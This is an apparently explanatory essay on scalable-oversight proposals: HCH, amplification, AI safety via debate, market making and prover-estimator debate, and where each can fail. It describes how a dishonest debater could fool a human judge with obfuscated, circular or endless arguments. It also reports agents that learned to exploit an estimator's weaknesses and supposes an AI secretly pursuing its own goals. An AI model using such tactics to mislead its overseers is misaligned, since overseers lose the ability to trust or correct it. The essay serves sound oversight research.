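Another difference is that a logical inductor receives proofs each day that eventually expose its mistakes about provable statements. Hugh gets no such feedback about ethics or economic policy, so the guarantees of logical induction wouldn't carry over to those questions even if someone could apply its framework to a person.

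### An equilibrium that no machine can reach

A commenter on Hubinger's post about complexity classes argued that the equilibrium might be irrelevant to anything people could build. He wrote that physical machines can't solve problems outside P. HCH and several related proposals would solve such problems at equilibrium, so no physical machine can be at that equilibrium. Existing safety arguments for these proposals concern how models behave at equilibrium, so they wouldn't show that the models people trained were safe.

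As another commenter noted, the argument depends on PSPACE being larger than P, which has not been proved. Hubinger's later result on EXP avoids this problem because EXP is provably larger than P. Therefore, no polynomial-time model can give all the answers that weak HCH would give if Hugh followed Hubinger's strategy.

A third commenter objected to the first premise. These proofs use the class P to stand for whatever a person can do unaided. Read that way, the premise means that nobody can build a machine to solve problems that people can't, which is much less plausible. If the premise instead refers literally to P, and people can solve everything in P as the proofs assume, it still follows that machines can't outdo people, so one of the assumptions must be dropped. Others pointed out that an ordinary computer, like a person, can solve small instances of problems outside P.

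These replies weaken the claim that useful machines can't go beyond P, but they don't show that training would reach an equilibrium. One commenter argued that results about perfect models are still worth having. He compared them to convergence proofs for reinforcement learning, which make him trust an algorithm more even though real training never meets their conditions. Hubinger accepted that arguments about the equilibrium don't necessarily apply to real models, but he didn't think this was necessarily bad for the proposals. He said it meant finding guarantees that also hold away from equilibrium.

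The bound of e/(1 − c) is a guarantee of this kind because it limits how far an imperfect model can be from the fixed point, but it doesn't cover the strategies in Hubinger's own proofs. In the PSPACE proof, each Hugh carries out one step of a computation and repeats the reply he gets about the rest, so c is 1. If the model makes a new mistake 1% of the time at each step, and later mistakes don't cancel earlier ones, a 100-step computation comes out right only 37% of the time. In the EXP proof, a Hugh may need three correct replies, so errors can grow even faster. For a 10^30-step computation to come out wrong less than 5% of the time without any correction along the way, the model could make a mistake only about once in 2 × 10^31 steps.

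## How debate and market making bring an argument to an end

Even if HCH has a single answer, nobody can consult a billion copies of Hugh to find it. Two proposals replace the tree of consultations with one argument that Hugh himself can follow. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of him until one gives up. In market making, one system predicts what he will think once no further argument would change his mind.

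### One path through the tree

An answer may contain a flaw too subtle for Hugh to notice. A second system could point it out, but its criticism may be flawed too, and so may the criticism of that criticism. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns this regress into a game. Two systems, Alice and Bob, each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. Hugh decides which of them said the most useful true things, and one player's win is the other's loss.

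In one example of debate, Hugh is deciding where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Hugh prefers Bali, which sounds warmer, until Alice points out that his passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate stops when a player resigns because they no longer believe another statement would change Hugh's mind. Hugh's own certainty isn't enough to stop it, since he might have felt sure after any of these statements.

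A counting problem shows how debate can replace a huge tree with one line of argument. Suppose Hugh wants to know how many primes there are below 1,048,576 (2^20). In HCH, he could ask about each half of the range and add the replies, and the Hughs below him could do the same until each had a single number to test. That takes about two million Hughs. In a debate, Alice gives a total and a count for each half. The right total is 82,025. If she says 82,026, at least one of her two counts must also be wrong, and Bob points out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. Hugh only has to do 20 additions and test that number. With perfect players, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE by debate.

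This works only if Bob can find the false half every time. Alice must also commit to her counts, or she could change them to suit whichever half he picks. Hugh must be able to judge the last claim and accept that one false count is enough to reject the whole answer, even if he found some of Alice's other points convincing. Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they regard as an empirical matter.

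The path must also end before time runs out. If it won't, Alice can say so, but she must defend that claim too. Suppose a debate may last 100 moves and the question is who wins a certain board game. Alice says the game goes on too long to tell. They play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out, and if the game is still going after 100 moves, she was right. This is better than a counter that runs out and leaves the last Hugh to guess. But debate would be useless if the best strategy were always to argue that nobody can know. Hugh would notice if Alice always pleaded ignorance, but he might not notice if she gave an answer when she should have pleaded ignorance and Bob couldn't prove that she should have.

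### A prediction that no argument moves

In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Hubinger proposes training a model M to predict what Hugh will think about a question at the end of the procedure. An adversary is given M's prediction and writes an argument meant to shift it as far as possible. M is given the argument and predicts again, and this continues until the predictions stop changing. Hubinger would then discard the adversary and keep M.

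For a yes-or-no question Q, write M(Q | s) for M's predicted probability of yes after the arguments s. The process is in equilibrium if, at every stage,

M(Q | s) = M(Q | s, x) for every argument x that the adversary could add,

and if M's last prediction matches the probability that Hugh himself gives after reading everything. M's first prediction, made before anybody has argued, is then already the view that Hugh would end up with.

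Market making is named after prediction markets, where people trade the same kind of shares as in logical induction. A trader with an argument that would raise the price from 40 cents to 80 could buy shares, make the argument and double their money. If the price stays at 40 cents, nobody seems to have such an argument. The adversary must care only about the next prediction, because an adversary that planned ahead could release its information in tiny pieces and collect a reward for each.

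A stable prediction may not exist. If Hugh believes whatever he read last, and a persuasive argument is always available on either side, then the last argument can overturn any prediction. His final view depends on when the exchange stops, much as the contrarian's answer depends on the number of levels. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which applies market making to groups of language models, describes the method as replacing a contest of persuasion with "an equilibrium of incentives". That seems too generous, since persuasion still determines the equilibrium, which is whatever view no further argument can move Hugh from.

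Hubinger expects this equilibrium to resemble the one in debate, except that it accounts for every position somebody could argue for, instead of just two. A commenter argued that market making can take many more steps than debate. In a debate, Hugh can accept a claim about half of a long list because Bob would have challenged it if it were false. In market making, he has no reason to trust the adversary's claims, so if he can add only two numbers at a time, he needs about a thousand arguments to add up a thousand numbers, compared with about ten rounds of debate.

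Hubinger replied that the adversary could quote M's own predictions. Hugh would listen to only two kinds of argument: that the sum of a one-number list is that number, and that the sum of a longer list is the total of M's predictions for its two halves. M has to be right about lists of one number, because otherwise the adversary could correct it. It then has to be right about lists of two, and so on for longer lists. This is again an induction on rank, where the rank is the length of the list.

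### Circular arguments

Without a rank, the adversary can use M's predictions to argue in a circle, much as Smith and Jones vouched for each other. It could justify 8 − 5 = 2 by quoting M's prediction that 2 + 5 = 8, and justify 2 + 5 = 8 by quoting M's prediction that 8 − 5 = 2. If the sums were too long for Hugh to check directly, he would find each step valid and never discover that both equations were false.

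Amplification has this problem too. To find 100 + 100, Hugh might ask the machine for 2 × 100, and the Hugh who gets that question might ask for 100 + 100 again. Nobody notices the loop, because each Hugh sees only his own question and the reply.

In a debate, both players can see the whole path from the original question. If Alice defends her answer to 100 + 100 with a claim about 2 × 100, and defends that claim with her answer to 100 + 100, Bob can point out that her argument is circular. The commenter who suggested this thought circles were less of a worry in debate than in the other two methods, but admitted to having "barely thought about it". Amplification can get part of this advantage, since a Hugh with Vaniver's stack trace could also spot the repetition, but debate adds an opponent with a reason to look for it.

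Bob can't expose a circle that is longer than the debate, and Demski pointed out that a liar can avoid circles. Suppose Alice proves that 2 + 2 = 4 in a few steps. Bob says that it is 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. If she asks why 2 + 3 = 6, he can say that 2 + 4 = 7, and so on. Each claim follows from the next, and none comes up twice. Bob would rather discuss this endless argument than look for a mistake in Alice's short one.

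One remedy is to deduct a small part of a player's score each time they pursue a claim further, and to have Hugh distrust disputed answers by default. Alice loses little because her argument soon reaches something Hugh can check. Bob loses the game if he keeps going deeper without reaching such a point, and Hugh ignores his answer if he doesn't go deeper. An answer with only circular or endless support therefore does no better than one with no support, as is also true under the least fixed point.

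### Arguments that defeat other arguments

So far, debate has relied on some version of the factored cognition hypothesis, the claim that hard questions break into parts that a person can handle in a short time. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020), Demski looks for an argument for debate that doesn't need this hypothesis.

Demski starts from Stuart Armstrong's conjecture that there are no indescribable hellworlds, meaning that if an outcome would violate Hugh's values, somebody could explain to Hugh how it does. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater. He doesn't think the conjecture is clearly true, but asks what else it could mean for something to violate "our values".

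This isn't enough, because a system trained to produce defeaters would learn to talk Hugh out of anything. Demski therefore also assumes that every bad defeater has a defeater, and that the same holds at every level. Two more assumptions came out in the comments: good arguments never have honest defeaters, though they may have dishonest ones that fool Hugh for a while, and the players can find the honest defeaters that exist.

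The scoring is meant to make them use these. After each statement, Hugh decides whether it defeats the previous one, assuming that nobody will defeat it in turn. If it does, the speaker gains one point and the opponent loses two. Suppose the debate ends after each turn with probability p. A false defeater that fools Hugh earns a point, but it costs two if the opponent gets a chance to expose it, so on average it is worth

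1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1.

This value is negative if p is below one half, so a beaten player does better by conceding. With a penalty of only one point, the lie would be worth p, and the player would keep arguing in the hope of getting the last word.

Demski's argument assumes part of what it is meant to establish, because there has to be a fact about which arguments are bad before the debate starts. He calls an argument bad if it looks valid but is flawed in some sense he leaves open. Defining a good argument through the debate itself, as one with no good defeater, doesn't always supply that fact. The definition is recursive, like HCH, and is guaranteed to pick out the good arguments only if every chain of defeaters ends. If two arguments defeat each other, for example, the definition allows either one to be the good one.

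Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, made a related objection in the comments. If every argument has something that would seem to defeat it, the players can't tell honest arguments from dishonest ones, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. So some good arguments must have no defeater, honest or dishonest. Demski was reluctant to assume this, since a clever enough adversary might find a persuasive reply to anything. He preferred to assume that dishonest defeaters are harder to find than honest ones, but he accepted that this is a claim about how training might go, not about the equilibrium, and that it would be hard to gain confidence in it.

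Shah also argued that Demski's assumptions imply a form of factored cognition after all. Debate needs only a weak form, in which some tree of subquestions exists that Hugh could check step by step, even if he could never have found it. Suppose B is the best objection to an answer A, and C defeats B. Then A stands because its best objection fails, B fails because C stands, and C stands because its own best objection fails. These steps form a tree, which has to be finite. Hugh can't check for himself that B is the best objection, so he has to trust the players about that.

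Demski replied that some truths have no supporting argument. If Plato ate fish two days before he met Socrates and no evidence of it survives, "fish" is the correct answer, but no exchange of defeaters leads to it. He also didn't claim that his debate could answer everything a vast HCH tree could. Shah conceded that the assumptions don't imply weak factored cognition as he had stated it. But a narrower version of his point holds wherever the chains of defeaters end and so settle a question. The chains then form a finite tree, and the question has a rank.

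### Flaws that nobody can find

A defeater may exist that nobody can find. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported on debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. They had found rules to deal with many dishonest tactics. For example, some debaters used an ambiguous word and chose its meaning later. To prevent this, the opponent could question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the point where the word was used. But a dishonest debater could still build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

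Alice and Bob are debating whether a 617-digit number is prime. It is the product of two large primes that nobody knows, and a quick test shows that it isn't prime. Alice says it is prime because it has no factors in any of ten ranges that together cover all the possibilities. Bob knows that at least one of her ten claims is false, but he can't tell which without learning roughly where a factor is. If he kept choosing correctly as Alice split the ranges further, he would factor the number. If he guesses, he will probably choose a true claim and lose.

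Alice can also defend any false statement F by picking a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claiming both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and neither player knows which. She can defend each claim with two more in a similar way, so that after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and only one is false. Hugh can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones may be long too. A liar can also respond to an honest proof by saying it must contain a mistake somewhere.

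The full HCH tree would find the false claim, provided that the claims at the bottom were simple enough for Hugh to judge, because some Hugh examines each of them. Debate can miss it because it follows only a single path through the tree. Barnes and Christiano concluded that they could trust a large argument only if checking steps at random would expose a flaw, either because the argument is fairly small or because it would take many errors to make it wrong. Similarly, in amplification, Hugh may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and he can't always tell when he has done this without unpacking the whole tree.

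### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a protocol in which Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability and no longer has to say which one is false. Alice then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. In each round she earns points if his new probabilities are inconsistent with his previous one in the direction she named. In the last round, where the rewards are largest, Hugh's judgment replaces Bob's probabilities.

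For the 617-digit number, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 10% chance of being false. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either. Whichever claim she picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points, and if she does the same one level down, he will be off by about one point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth on average, without using much more computation than she does. Their bound on his work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, so Alice can't use many at once.

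The protocol makes an honest Alice's task harder. Suppose her proof has nine steps, all correct and all necessary. Bob gives each step a 5% chance of being wrong and says no two can both be wrong, so by his estimates the proof has a 45% chance of failing. But whichever step Alice chooses, she can show only that he was off by five percentage points.

To rule this out, an honest prover needs a stable argument. In the corrected version of the paper, from July 2026, a decomposition is ρ-stable if the following holds for every ε. Take any joint distribution over the answers to the subclaims in which each answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. Then

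the probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε.

The errors may occur together or separately, whichever does more damage. The original definition limited conditional probabilities instead, and it contained a mistake. The smallest ρ that works is the fractional block sensitivity of the conclusion. This quantity, from the theory of Boolean functions, roughly measures how many separate ways there are to overturn the conclusion.

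For Alice's proof, ρ is 9, because an error in any of the nine steps is enough to break it. If she instead relies on a majority of nine experiments and all of them support her, at least five must be wrong to overturn the result. If each experiment is wrong with probability at most ε, the average number of wrong answers is at most 9ε, so the probability that five or more are wrong is at most 9ε/5, and ρ is 1.8. Bob's 5% doubt about each experiment then adds up to at most 9% doubt about the result.

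Stability also affects the cost of training. With d levels, it takes on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal about who is right. For ten levels with nine subclaims each, the figures are:

| What the conclusion rests on | ρ | ρ^10 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of nine, all in favour | 1.8 | about 360 |
| Majority of nine, split 7–2 | 2.33 | about 4,800 |
| Majority of nine, split 5–4 | 5 | about 9.8 million |
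| All nine steps of a proof | 9 | about 3.5 billion |

Like c in the convergence condition, ρ limits how much errors can grow as they move up from one level to the next. But a debate has a fixed number of levels, so ρ can be larger than 1, though errors can then grow at each level.

If the argument is stable and Alice can answer every subclaim, she does better by being honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if each of these conditions fails on no more than 1% of questions, Alice is wrong on fewer than 5% of questions once training gets close enough to equilibrium. In this equilibrium, Alice commits to a strategy and Bob plays his best response to it.

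This method is a poor fit for questions that depend on tiny differences in probability. When the evidence splits 5–4, or one policy is only slightly better than another, small errors in the parts can reverse the conclusion. An honest Alice may then be unable to win, and Hugh doesn't learn the answer even if both players know it. He is less likely to be misled, because the proof that Bob can beat false arguments on average doesn't require stability, though it does assume Hugh judges the last round correctly. HCH may still have a single, correct answer to such a question, since a nine-step proof has a rank even if it is fragile.

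Mathematical claims may not need debate, since computers can check formal proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring such proofs for mathematical subclaims and using their protocol for claims that rest on noisy evidence. The original version of their paper also suggested supporting a fragile claim with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a vote. However, the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent, and if it isn't, the vote may be stable but wrong.

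Barnes commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the AI Alignment Forum post in which Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol. She praised the mathematics but didn't think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which offers a newer protocol, likewise credits prover-estimator debate with avoiding obfuscated arguments only where sufficiently stable decompositions exist.

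Even when arguments are stable, training may not find the honest equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents to play prover-estimator games and found that the agents either learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into equilibria that conveyed no information.

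## Whether a determinate answer is a correct one

Suppose Hugh says "forty miles" whenever anyone asks him about a distance. HCH then has exactly one answer to every such question. The answer settles at depth 0, and it is nearly always wrong. Ranks and convergence conditions can't make it correct, because they concern how Hugh's answers depend on the machine, and this Hugh never uses it.

Distances, how gravity works, and whether a number is prime don't depend on what Hugh thinks, so HCH can be plainly wrong on questions like these.

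### HCH as a standard and as a method

People make two claims for HCH. One is that it defines what a good answer is, and the other is that its answers are good by some other standard, such as truth.

Christiano mostly makes the first, since he proposed both considered judgment and HCH as definitions. But in his essay on considered judgment, he asks whether the answers are "actually any good", which makes sense only if there is something else to compare them with. He was optimistic because he thought at least one good strategy for using the machine exists and that people can find it.

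In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Barnes introduced HCH as "one kind of model for what a good answer to a question is", namely what a person would say with more thought and resources. She then described a further claim, that the tree gives aligned answers because it consists entirely of people trying to answer well. Those answers can still be wrong, since people who are all trying to answer well can all be mistaken.

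*Epistemology of HCH*, an essay on the different ways people use the idea, treats the first claim as a philosophical one. On this view, HCH should fit people's intuitions about enlightened judgment, for example that it draws on many perspectives and doesn't change without new information. Nobody can check HCH against real enlightened judgments, because there are none to observe, but its answers to factual questions can be checked against the facts. If HCH said that 8,633 was prime, it would be wrong, because 8,633 is 89 × 97. So on factual questions, the first claim holds only to the extent that the second does.

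### Four premises

The case for the second claim needs roughly these premises:

1. Every hard question splits into easier ones, and those split again, until each part is something Hugh can answer in his hour.
2. Hugh can find such a split and tell it from a bad one.
3. Given the right answers to the parts, he can combine them in the time he has.
4. He makes few enough mistakes that he can correct them faster than he adds new ones.

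If all four premises hold and the questions have ranks, HCH's answers are correct by the same induction that worked for chess. Chess easily meets the first three because its rules supply a way to split each question and combine the replies. Christiano accepts that most questions don't break down so neatly, but he still expects being able to consider every intermediate question to matter a lot, even for a question like how best to get to the moon.

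The factored cognition hypothesis bundles the first three premises together, and Rafael Harth argues that this is a mistake.

### Splits that exist but that Hugh can't find

Harth's model assigns each statement in a set a difficulty, which is a positive number. An explanation of a statement s is a list of other statements, ending with the statement that the rest together imply s. Because the list includes this implication, anyone who doubts s must doubt something on it.

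In Harth's ideal debate, the opponent keeps choosing which statement the honest player must explain next, so the debate is only as hard for the judge as the last statement. The honest player can also choose, from every possible explanation, the one easiest to defend.

In one of Harth's exercises, Hugh succeeds if he finds an explanation whose statements have a total difficulty of at most 100, but he can look at only 100 explanations, picked at random. Suppose that s has a million explanations and only one is easy enough. The honest debater uses that one. Hugh has nobody to pick it out for him, so he has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, and adding more hard explanations can make that chance arbitrarily small.

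Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes shows the same gap. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add one. The result has a prime factor that isn't on the list, so no finite list is complete. Someone with school mathematics can check every step. But as Harth points out, many people who didn't know the proof would never think to ask whether they could build a new prime from a list of old ones.

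The factored cognition hypothesis therefore has two forms. Debate needs only the weak form that Shah described, in which every correct answer has a tree that the judge could check. HCH needs the stronger form, in which it returns the correct answer to every question, because the Hughs have to find the tree as well as check it. Ideal debate is like HCH with an oracle that gives each Hugh the right way to split the question.

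### Trying everything

Harth set aside the possibility that the Hughs might try every split, which a reviewer thought was too restrictive. If each Hugh asks two questions, a tree with 99 levels below the top contains about 10^30 Hughs. Each round of amplification adds one level, so training could approximate such a tree in 99 rounds if the model imitated perfectly, or perhaps a hundred times as many if it didn't. The reviewer didn't expect reasoning at that scale to look anything like one person's.

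Even then, a completely blind search would cover only short texts. If each Hugh at the bottom examines one text, 99 levels cover every text of about 12 characters. Finding a proof of 1,000 characters this way would take 8,000 levels. The definition of HCH allows such a search, but no training process could imitate it without finding a shortcut.

Exhaustive search also depends entirely on Hugh's ability to recognise a good answer. Christiano describes it as reducing the problem of finding the best option to that of reliably telling which option is better. Suppose that one text in 10^20 is a sound argument, and that one in 10^15 is an unsound argument that would fool Hugh. He is very hard to fool by ordinary standards, but 99.999% of the texts he accepts are unsound. Christiano acknowledges that a search like this may turn up something "very persuasive without being accurate". In mathematics,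 Hugh can require formal proofs and check them by computer, so the rate of false acceptances can be practically zero. No such checker exists for arguments about history or medicine.

### What an hour leaves out

Even if all the replies are correct, Hugh may not have time to use them. Harth compares him with a person who thinks about the question alone for a hundred years. Both split the question into parts, but the lone thinker can go back and forth between asking and answering millions of times, while Hugh has only an hour. This matters because good questions tend to come out of earlier answers. In one of Harth's examples, a woman trying to predict whether China or the United States will lead in advanced AI has to weigh various considerations before she realises she should ask what share of each country's AI work aims at general intelligence.

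As a rough model, Harth supposes that each answer improves a person's understanding by a fraction c, so t answers multiply it by (1 + c)^t. If c is 10% and Hugh asks 60 questions in his hour, his understanding grows about 300-fold. The lone thinker has to work out each answer for herself, so she might gain only a thousandth as much from each. She would still catch up after about 57,000 questions. At one a minute, that would take four months of eight-hour days, and she has a century to think. In this model, some questions are too hard for Hugh even if the machine answers all his subquestions perfectly, and the induction fails at the easiest such question.

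Hugh could ask the machine what to ask, and Christiano counts this among the main uses of considered judgment. Harth replies that if good questions depend on the progress someone has already made, finding the perfect ones is about as hard as solving the problem.

But Hugh can partly get around the one-hour limit by working for an hour, writing down everything he has learned, and asking the machine to continue from his notes. A chain of 876,600 Hughs would put in the same hundred years as the lone thinker, and the number of hours left would serve as a rank. The chain loses whatever doesn't fit into notes, and Harth calls this the translation problem. Some skills, such as reading X-rays, come only from seeing a great many examples, and nobody can teach them in writing to someone who has only an hour. People also leave things out of their notes when they don't realize those things matter. Harth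 believes that his own idea of an ideal debate began as a footnote, and a Hugh in the same position might have left it out of his answer. The pointers in strong HCH help with missing context, since Hugh can go back and ask, but they don't give him skills that take years to learn.

Slepnev raised a similar doubt about his ten-level tree, in which people with one day each do about three million years of thinking in total. Christiano had guessed that the tree could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity. In the comments on Christiano's HCH post, Slepnev replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. He asked what a typical day would look like for people at different levels of the tree, and nobody in the thread answered.

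The tree has plenty of labour, since Einstein needed only eight years to get from his first idea about gravity to the finished theory. But each Hugh has only one day. A billion of them are at the bottom, with no one to consult. Those higher up can ask for the result of a calculation, but they have to know which calculation they need and understand the reply well enough to use it. They could follow written rules for calculus without understanding why the rules work, as a computer does. Somebody would still have to think of applying those rules to curved space, and it isn't obvious which Hugh could.

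### The four-year-old

Christiano's four-year-old, who consults copies of himself about political economy, fails for a different reason. He doesn't think to ask how to approach the question, and he couldn't do much with the answer, so extra levels don't help. Christiano adds that an adult with a few seconds per question would do badly too.

This is awkward for anyone who trusts their own considered judgment. A smarter person might look back on it and say the process was fine, but "they were just not smart enough to implement it". Christiano replies that there is a good chance that adults are past a threshold he calls universality. They know to ask about methods, and a few days gives them time to act on what they hear. He thinks such a threshold clearly exists in simple domains. In chess, for example, the four-year-old would still play terribly with the machine, while an adult would probably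 play perfectly.

Chess may be a misleading example, because the method is so easy to state. Perhaps a patient four-year-old could learn to carry out one step of a Turing machine by finding a symbol on a chart and copying what is next to it. If the children never made mistakes, Hubinger's proofs would apply to a tree of them, and they could run any program that fitted within their messages. They still wouldn't know which program to run to answer a question about political economy. Adults have better ideas about methods, but they face the same limit, because Hugh can only get advice about methods from other copies of himself, and the copies at the bottom of the tree have only their own ideas. Human history offers some support for a threshold. People whose brains were much like ours got from stone tools to modern physics by writing things down and dividing up the work, but they also had experiments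 and long educations.

Christiano says that if there is no threshold, the child's failure is strong evidence that adults will get wrong answers too. He thinks this might be acceptable, because their considered judgment would probably still be much wiser than they are.

### Better informed than any rival

Christiano later tried to make universality more precise. In *Towards formalizing universality*, one set of beliefs, E₁, dominates another, E₂, from the point of view of a judge with beliefs E₀, if

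E₀[X | Φ] = E₀[E₁[X] | Φ]

for every quantity X and every simple fact Φ about what E₁ and E₂ contain. Here E[X] is the value that someone with beliefs E expects X to have. Suppose that the judge learns that HCH gives a 70% chance of rain and that some program gives 20%. If HCH dominates the program, the judge's own estimate should be 70%, because the program's opinion adds nothing to what HCH has already taken into account. HCH is universal if, with a suitable budget, it dominates every computation in this way.

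The hard cases are programs that work for reasons nobody understands. If a program derives good predictions from a few axioms, HCH can follow the reasoning, see that the axioms explain the data, and come to trust them. But a program might forecast the stock market by finding a matrix that maximises a certain function under certain constraints. The matrix's entries might encode accurate beliefs about the world, although no clear argument shows why. HCH would have to infer from the program's record that it works, and also work out what the entries mean. Christiano was tentatively hopeful, but he worried much more about computations that "just work" than about ones that rely on explicit reasoning. Barnes had a similar concern about debate, because checking whether a rule of thumb fits all the training data may mean going through all of it.

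People can also reach answers in ways they can't explain. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* uses the example of Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician known for his sudden insights. He once heard a puzzle about a street with between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1, in which the numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as those to its right. He immediately gave a continued fraction that solved the whole class of such problems. A tree of Hughs could solve the puzzle by trying all 451 possible street lengths, and would find house 204 in a street of 288. It is less clear that the tree could match him on a problem where nobody knows what to try. A sceptic objected that HCH might first have to work out how a Ramanujan-like program reasons, and that this could take vastly more than the slightly larger budget Christiano hopes for.

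Even if HCH were universal in this sense, its answers might not be true, because the definition depends on the judge. Christiano notes that a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from his perspective unless he believes that she knows everything he knows. He accepts this because he wants to remove a reason for expecting trouble, and he thinks it's impossible to guarantee that nothing will go wrong. But a judge who shares Hugh's mistakes will trust HCH exactly where it is wrong, just as a four-year-old might find a tree of four-year-olds entirely convincing.

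### Mistakes that every copy makes

The fourth premise, that Hugh can correct mistakes faster than he makes them, depends on the kind of mistakes he makes. Suppose he gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right. If his mistakes are random, so that each copy has an independent 20% chance of getting any question wrong, a majority of nine copies is wrong only about 2% of the time. If instead his mistakes come from false beliefs that every copy shares, all nine copies give the same answers, and the majority is still wrong on 20% of the questions.

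Adding depth doesn't remove such an error either. If Hugh believes that heavy stones fall faster than light ones, so does every Hugh who gets a question about falling objects, and the answers built on theirs inherit the mistake. He might discover the mistake if the belief conflicts with something else he believes. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If the belief were true, the light stone would slow the heavy one down, but the pair would also fall faster than the heavy stone alone, because together they weigh more. A tree of Hughs could find this contradiction and give up the belief, but some false beliefs are consistent with everything else Hugh thinks.

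Wei Dai, an independent researcher who criticised this kind of definition before HCH had its name, has asked why anyone should expect HCH to do well when human reasoning seems so unreliable. He argued that nearly everyone is overconfident about all kinds of topics, and he thought that even most professional decision theorists favour the wrong theory. He also suggested that the AI companies that rely on such schemes should bear the burden of proof, rather than their critics.

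In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give the example of the aether, the medium through which 19th-century physicists widely believed light travels. Physicists had to give up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. If Hugh were a physicist in 1880, a vast tree of his copies might come to doubt the aether, but they couldn't know the result of an experiment that nobody had done. Christiano lets people run experiments while they answer, but only ones that fit into a few days. Bowkis and colleagues note that science corrects its errors less well in fields where hypotheses are hard to test, such as psychology. HCH is in a similar position because it mostly works from evidence that Hugh already has.

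### Allowing for unknown errors

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) tries to account for such errors in debate. (Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors.) His model has a verifier M, a huge tree of reasoning that consults a human oracle H at its lowest level. H gives each question a probability distribution over answers. Running M in full would take too long, so he uses a debate instead. HCH is closer to the full tree, but it has people at every level.

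In a comment elsewhere, Irving distinguishes two conditions for safety. The full computation must be safe even with some errors, and training must produce something close to that computation. Systematic human bias can break the first condition, in which case a perfect debate would only reach the wrong answer sooner. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in this kind of oversight.

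Irving's remedy assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from some distribution μ, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim, and Bob may choose a set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ. Whenever the debate reaches one of those questions, Bob can replace H's answer with any answer he likes. If the debaters' abilities are unlimited, Alice wins exactly when her argument succeeds whichever set Bob chooses and whatever answers he substitutes.

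For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may overrule ten answers. If Alice's claim depends on a single answer, he overrules that one and wins. If she relies on a majority of 25 separate answers and all of them support her, he can overrule only ten, and 15 still support her. Asking H the same question 25 times wouldn't help, because a false belief would affect every reply. Alice needs different questions that lead to the same conclusion. A careful Hugh could use the same strategy in HCH, although he would have no opponent to look for weak points.

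The human error rate depends heavily on the distribution μ of questions. People may make mistakes on only 1% of the questions they usually get, but debaters might steer towards strange questions that all belong to that 1%. HCH has this problem as well, since the copies of the human deep in the tree may get questions that nobody would normally ask.

In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked which claims could survive this treatment. He imagined replacing the person with an oracle that knows which programs halt, with μ spread evenly over all programs. If the dispute is about one program and Alice can't settle it without the oracle, Bob can overrule every relevant answer, because together they concern only a tiny fraction of all programs. Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε without known right answers to compare with. Irving suggested that for some questions, a larger team of experts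 with more time could supply better answers. Otherwise, people could raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little. He admitted that this second option "isn't amazing", since it sets the allowance for error by what is useful rather than by how often people are wrong.

### Evidence that isn't independent

Asking different questions is useful only if the answers don't tend to be wrong together. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people may misjudge how independent the answers are even when each one is sound. In their example, an AI doing safety research produces ten papers, each with evidence that the AI's successor isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. Together the papers are strong evidence if they are independent, but much weaker evidence if all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave.

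An invented example shows how much a shared assumption can weaken the evidence from several papers. Suppose the successor is initially as likely to be dangerous as safe, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the successor is safe. Ten independent papers make the odds 3^10 to 1, or about 59,000 to 1, in favour of safety. If the papers all depend on one assumption and amount to a single piece of evidence, the odds are 3 to 1, which leaves a 25% chance that the successor is dangerous.

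If Hugh sends each of the ten papers to a different copy, he gets back ten correct assessments, each written without reference to the others, and has to combine them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate and similar methods rely on this step being straightforward, as it is when a conclusion follows by deduction from its parts. Probabilities are harder to combine when they depend on each other in complicated ways, and checking the papers in pairs may not reveal the dependence. For example, if two people each toss a fair coin and a third reports only whether the results match, any two of these three facts are independent, but any two determine the third. Ten papers form 1,013 groups of two or more in which there could be some dependence.

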